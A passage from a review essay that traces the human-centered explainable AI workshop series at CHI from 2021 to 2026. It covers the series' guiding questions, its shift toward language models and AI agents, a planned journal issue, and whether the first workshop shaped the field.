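This case also addresses the question in the HCXAI call about going beyond one person and one machine. It is awkward for LEx because the designer is supposed to choose a layer to suit the recipient, but here a surgeon, a patient and the patient's daughter would all hear the same explanation. The patient may not be able to bear hearing a survival estimate that the surgeon needs in full.

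Müller-Birn and colleagues say they chose the cases to show that "apparently small differences" call for different methods. But the differences aren't small. One case involves a privacy technique, another a tool for studying YouTube, and the third a system that nobody had built, so it's no surprise that they needed different methods. To support the claim, the team would need two projects that were alike in all but one respect. They also couldn't say whether they had chosen the right methods, because all three projects were still under way.

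Before they began, the data-donation team asked who needed an explanation. Their answer, patients, was reasonable but incomplete, and they found the other audience only by trying to design something. This suggests that designers should keep returning to the question, though that is harder to plan and budget for than settling it at the first meeting.

### How the papers answer who, why and where

| Paper | Who | Why | Where | Evidence |
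|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Huang | Mostly lay users, as represented in the question bank | The main subject: which questions explanations should answer | AI that processes text | 218 papers compared with 43 questions; no new user study |
| Singh and colleagues | The person receiving the explanation, whose sensitivities may differ from the designer's | One of the framework's opening questions | Indirectly, through the stakes | Earlier studies and worked examples; no test of the framework |
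| Müller-Birn and colleagues | Patients, clinical researchers, a media researcher and people at treatment meetings | Informed consent, critical reading of results and shared decisions | Hospitals and media research | The team's experience in three unfinished projects |

The three papers address "why" best. Shen and Huang discuss it in the most detail, and their survey provides the most solid evidence, though it covers what researchers published rather than what helps users. Müller-Birn and colleagues address "who" most fully because they describe getting it wrong. The papers address "where" least well. Singh and colleagues replace it with "how" in their list of questions, and although Müller-Birn and colleagues describe several settings, none of the papers compares the same explanation in two settings.

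None of the three papers reports a new experiment with users, which is not a serious flaw in a short workshop paper. The frameworks and the case studies could also inform each other. Singh and colleagues need to find out what people are sensitive about, and talking with rejected loan applicants, as the Berlin team planned to do with patients, would be a good start.

The call's question about the Global South goes unanswered in all three, though some of the other 21 papers may have addressed it.

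## What later workshops kept and changed

The HCXAI workshop returned to CHI every year from 2022 to 2026. Its focus moved from harmful explanations to large language models, and then to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

| Workshop | Main concerns | Organizers who had also organized the first |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, online | Harmful explanations and accountability | 5 of 8 |
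| 2023, planned as online | Practical interventions | 4 of 9 |
| 2024 | Large language models | 4 of 8 |
| 2025, Yokohama | Civic AI, false statements by language models, audits and the Global South | 3 of 8 |
| 2026, Barcelona | AI agents | 2 of 6 |

The themes for 2025 and 2026 come from lists that CHI 2025 (2024) and CHI 2026 (2025) published in advance, but papers confirm that both workshops took place. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) cites a paper presented at the 2025 workshop and is itself in the proceedings of the 2026 workshop. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) report a study they presented in Barcelona.

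Only Ehsan and Riener helped organize all six. Wachter, the one legal scholar, left after the first, just before accountability became a larger theme.

### The common core

In 2022 Ehsan and colleagues again aimed to operationalize human-centered ideas at the conceptual, methodological and technical levels, as they did in 2023 and 2024. They kept interpretive flexibility and still didn't want to impose one meaning on the field. Their call for papers again asked about who, why and where.

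The list of guiding questions grew from nine to thirteen, but the organizers dropped the one about going beyond one person and one machine. A new question about conflicts of values between stakeholders was similar, but people can have conflicting values without using a system together the way the surgeon and patient would in the Berlin team's treatment meetings.

The 2022 workshop stayed online because of Covid, unequal access to vaccines, and visa restrictions. Meeting online also let the organizers hold it after Ramadan and Eid instead of during CHI week. By their count, the first two workshops together drew more than 220 people, so the second was about as popular as the first. They planned another online workshop for 2023, partly because CHI's rooms might have been too small. In 2026 the workshop had two 90-minute sessions, compared with eight hours in 2021.

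### Two meanings of "when"

The question "when" first came up in the background section of the 2022 proposal, where it concerned the timing of explanations. Designers usually show an explanation alongside a decision or shortly afterwards, and Ehsan and colleagues pointed out that there were no general principles for choosing between showing it then and leaving it for later review. They imagined a physician who sees an AI system's explanations during a busy shift and returns to them when there is time to think. They also cited a study in which physicians' receptivity to a system's predictions changed with stress and fatigue. If the same physician in the same hospital needs a different explanation at the end of a shift, designers have to consider "when" as well as "who", "why" and "where".

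A year later, Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues put "when" in the call for papers, but their example, "when to trust the AI's explanations vs. not", is about reliability. A driver might learn to trust a car's explanations in dry weather and doubt them in fog, regardless of when the car gives them. Reliability and timing are both worth asking about, but using "when" for both creates the sort of confusion the organizers had complained about in the rest of the field.

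### Explanations that manipulate

The 2021 participants contributed most clearly to the list of harms. Ehsan and colleagues turned the participants' concerns about weaponized explanations, accountability and ethics washing into guiding questions for 2022. They distinguished deliberate manipulation from accidental harm, such as over-trust caused by an explanation that triggers a cognitive bias. They also asked what to do about organizations that put growth and AI adoption above everything else. One 2022 paper session covered dark patterns and other problems.

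For the 2023 workshop, the organizers wanted to move from describing such problems to addressing them. They asked how to design XAI systems that resist dark patterns, and whether explanations could have impact assessments like those that already existed for algorithms.

The first idea is difficult because the company designing an explanation is often the one that would profit from making it manipulative. A lender that earns more when customers accept its offers has little reason to build a safeguard against its own persuasive wording. Impact assessments seem more promising because a regulator could demand one and check it.

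The organizers also invited 60- to 90-second videos about imagined futures for XAI, including one in which most AI came from the Global South. They hoped to attract artists, activists and policymakers who would not write an academic paper.

### The challenge from large language models

By 2024 many people were using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ehsan and colleagues asked whether opening the black box was "still a realistic goal" for these models. Like other neural networks, they are too complex for people to follow, and companies often keep the weights secret. The models can also generate explanations of their own output in fluent English, but, as with Frogger, the explanations may not be accurate.

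The organizers cited a 2023 OpenAI project that used one language model to explain individual neurons in another. Such explanations may help a developer, but they are of little use to a patient who has received bad advice from a chatbot.

Two of the organizers, Ehsan and Riedl (2024), gave their own answer later that year in *Explainable AI Reloaded*. They argued that the field should expect less from opening the black box and look for explanations outside it, around its edges and at its seams. The firewall case, in which analysts saw what their colleagues had done with similar advice, is an example of looking outside. Seams are places where the assumptions behind a system don't match the conditions in which people use it. For example, a hospital might use a diagnostic system trained on much younger patients than the hospital treats. A physician who knows this has good reason to be skeptical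 of the system, even without understanding its weights.

But this kind of information can't reveal whether a model's stated reason was the real one, and if all the analysts have made the same mistake, showing them each other's decisions will spread it. Someone still needs to study the inside of the model, even if most users never see the results.

In 2025 the organizers proposed using benchmarks to deal with hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. In 2021 they had been wary of standard metrics. Benchmarks are easier to defend for hallucinations, because whether a statement is false depends much less on the audience than whether an explanation is helpful. The other themes in 2025 were public participation in civic AI, links with auditing and public policy, and better representation of issues from the Global South. The organizers had been asking about the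 Global South since 2021, so they evidently thought the earlier workshops hadn't done enough.

### From explaining decisions to supervising agents

For the 2026 workshop, Ehsan and colleagues wrote that agents undermine existing approaches to explainability because they plan in several steps, use tools with real consequences and coordinate with other systems. Users need to know what chain of actions an agent could set off, what the risks are and why the agent is taking so long. The organizers conceded that "even our expanded HCXAI frameworks struggle" with these challenges.

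When an explanation arrives matters more for agents than for most earlier systems. A bank can explain a refused loan afterwards and the applicant can still appeal, but if an agent is about to delete a database, an explanation is most useful beforehand. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* proposes that agents explain their actions, uncertainty and coordination with other agents, and that users decide when to see each kind of explanation.

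Elsayed and Jones, who work for the AI governance company Credo AI, interviewed 10 practitioners and drew on a survey of 370 executives. The practitioners worried, among other things, that an agent can inherit the permissions of the employee who created it. If a hospital employee with access to patient records shares an agent with a colleague who lacks that access, the colleague may be able to get the records by asking the agent. A chart of the words that influenced the agent's answer would not reveal the problem.

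The practitioners wanted a list of all the company's agents, a card for each showing its owner, tools and permissions, and a trace of what each agent had done. In the survey, 76.1 percent of executives rated audit trails as critical or highly critical, and slightly more, 80.2 percent, gave those ratings to safeguards that automatically block an agent when it breaks a rule.

This is a useful answer to who needs explanations, but it covers only the people in charge of governance, and the patient whose records leaked might want to know something else. Credo AI has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells governance software and Elsayed and Jones recommend that governance platforms generate the cards automatically.

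### The journal issue and the conference that didn't happen

In 2021 the organizers' plans also included a special journal issue and workshops at other conferences. *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* (TiiS) accepted their proposal for an issue. Kleanthous (2022) published the call, *TiiS Special Issue on Human-centered Explainable AI*, in January 2022, with a deadline of 21 February and tentative publication in December. Ehsan, Liao and Riedl were three of the six guest editors, alongside Styliani Kleanthous, Alison Smith-Renner and Advait Sarkar.

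Authors could submit expanded conference papers if at least 30 percent of the work was new, but the call did not mention the workshop. The organizers hoped to include papers from the 2022 workshop, which looks unrealistic because the deadline was more than two months before CHI.

The special issue did not appear on time. According to the University of Utah's *Table of contents for issues of ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*, the December 2022 issue instead featured highlights of the intelligent user interfaces conference IUI 2021, and neither of the next two issues was about human-centered XAI. The organizers nevertheless listed the special issue as an outcome when they proposed their third workshop. Searches did not show whether it came out later or included any expanded workshop papers.

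The closest thing to an HCXAI workshop at another conference was an online workshop on human-centered AI at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2022. Liao and Hal Daumé III, who had joined the HCXAI organizers that year, organized it with five other people. Its first panel was on XAI, but the workshop's subject was broader.

The idea of a separate HCXAI conference came later. In 2022 Ehsan and colleagues said they would explore it if enough participants were interested. Their model was FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that had grown out of workshops. In 2023 they planned to discuss with participants whether to start a conference and how to organize it. Three years later HCXAI was still a workshop at CHI, one of 69. By contrast, the stated purpose of a health technology workshop at CHI 2025 was to prepare an independent conference.

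### Many guidelines, little agreement

The first workshop called for concrete design guidelines, and there are now many. Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, found 330 design principles in 35 papers and sorted them into 43 categories and four main areas. They also proposed defining HCXAI as a design process rather than a technique, a sign that researchers had not yet agreed on what the term means. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), another literature review, adds a design framework called HERMES.

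Testing with intended users has made less progress. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (October 2026) described human-centered evaluations of XAI as still "relatively limited" and noted that they rarely draw on the cognitive or social sciences. The call for UCEX-XAI (2025), a workshop on user-centered explanations, also described a remaining gap between AI explanations and users' needs. Both are judgments rather than counts, and workshop organizers have an incentive to describe their problem as unsolved. But they are consistent with the continued use of self-reported understanding, which Nimmo and colleagues had shown to be unreliable.

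Researchers have evaluation methods in common, such as Hoffman's satisfaction scale, but they have no agreed way to decide which method suits which users and settings, a need raised at the first workshop.

### Did the first workshop set an agenda?

Until 2024 the organizers said they wanted conceptual, methodological and technical progress. In 2025 and 2026 they wrote that their community had already made an important "conceptual, methodological, and technical impact". The repeated wording shows how consistent the series has been, but not whether it influenced anyone outside it.

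Other researchers have adopted the term. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) credits HCXAI with challenging the assumption that technical fidelity is enough, and *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* treats it as an established approach. But Ehsan and Riedl had introduced the idea in 2020, so the workshop may not have caused its spread. Elsayed and Jones cite the 2023 workshop proposal, though they were writing for the same workshop series.

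In October 2021, Liao and Varshney already referred to a research community of human-centered XAI, though Liao had helped organize the workshop. In 2024, Information Matters' *The Explainability Imperative* called the HCXAI community "small and striving for influence" and contrasted it with the numerous and well-funded researchers in the rest of XAI.

The shift towards users also had other sources. The organizers cited a research agenda for explainable systems that human-computer interaction researchers had presented at CHI in 2018. The work by Mohseni and Hoffman on evaluation dates from the same year. The December 2022 issue of TiiS had at least four articles on explanations and their users, covering user-centered explanations, the effects of explanations on decisions, users' backgrounds and the questions users ask. All four came out of IUI 2021, held in April 2021, a few weeks before the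 first HCXAI workshop.

The workshop's keynote speaker also had an outlet outside it. *Special issue on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Miller, Hoffman and colleagues, introduced 27 articles chosen from 97 submissions to the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The issue appeared in June 2022 and covered research from 2020 and 2021, including human-centered studies. In Germany, TRR 318's *Call for Abstracts* announced the fourth conference in a separate series, on "social XAI", which treats explainability as a social practice.

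By 2025 human-centered XAI also had a place at general AI conferences. It was one of three special tracks at the IJCAI 2025 workshop on XAI. At CHI 2026, one workshop was about how people can tell which of several agents is responsible for an outcome, and another was about how to make human oversight of AI effective. Both topics would have suited HCXAI, but neither workshop's description mentions it.

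The evidence is consistent with the view that the workshop gave people already moving in this direction a place to meet and helped popularize a name for their work. Showing that it set the agenda would require finding researchers outside the series who built on a method or research question from the 2021 workshop. The best-documented carryover from 2021 is the set of questions about manipulation and ethics washing, which the organizers themselves took up.
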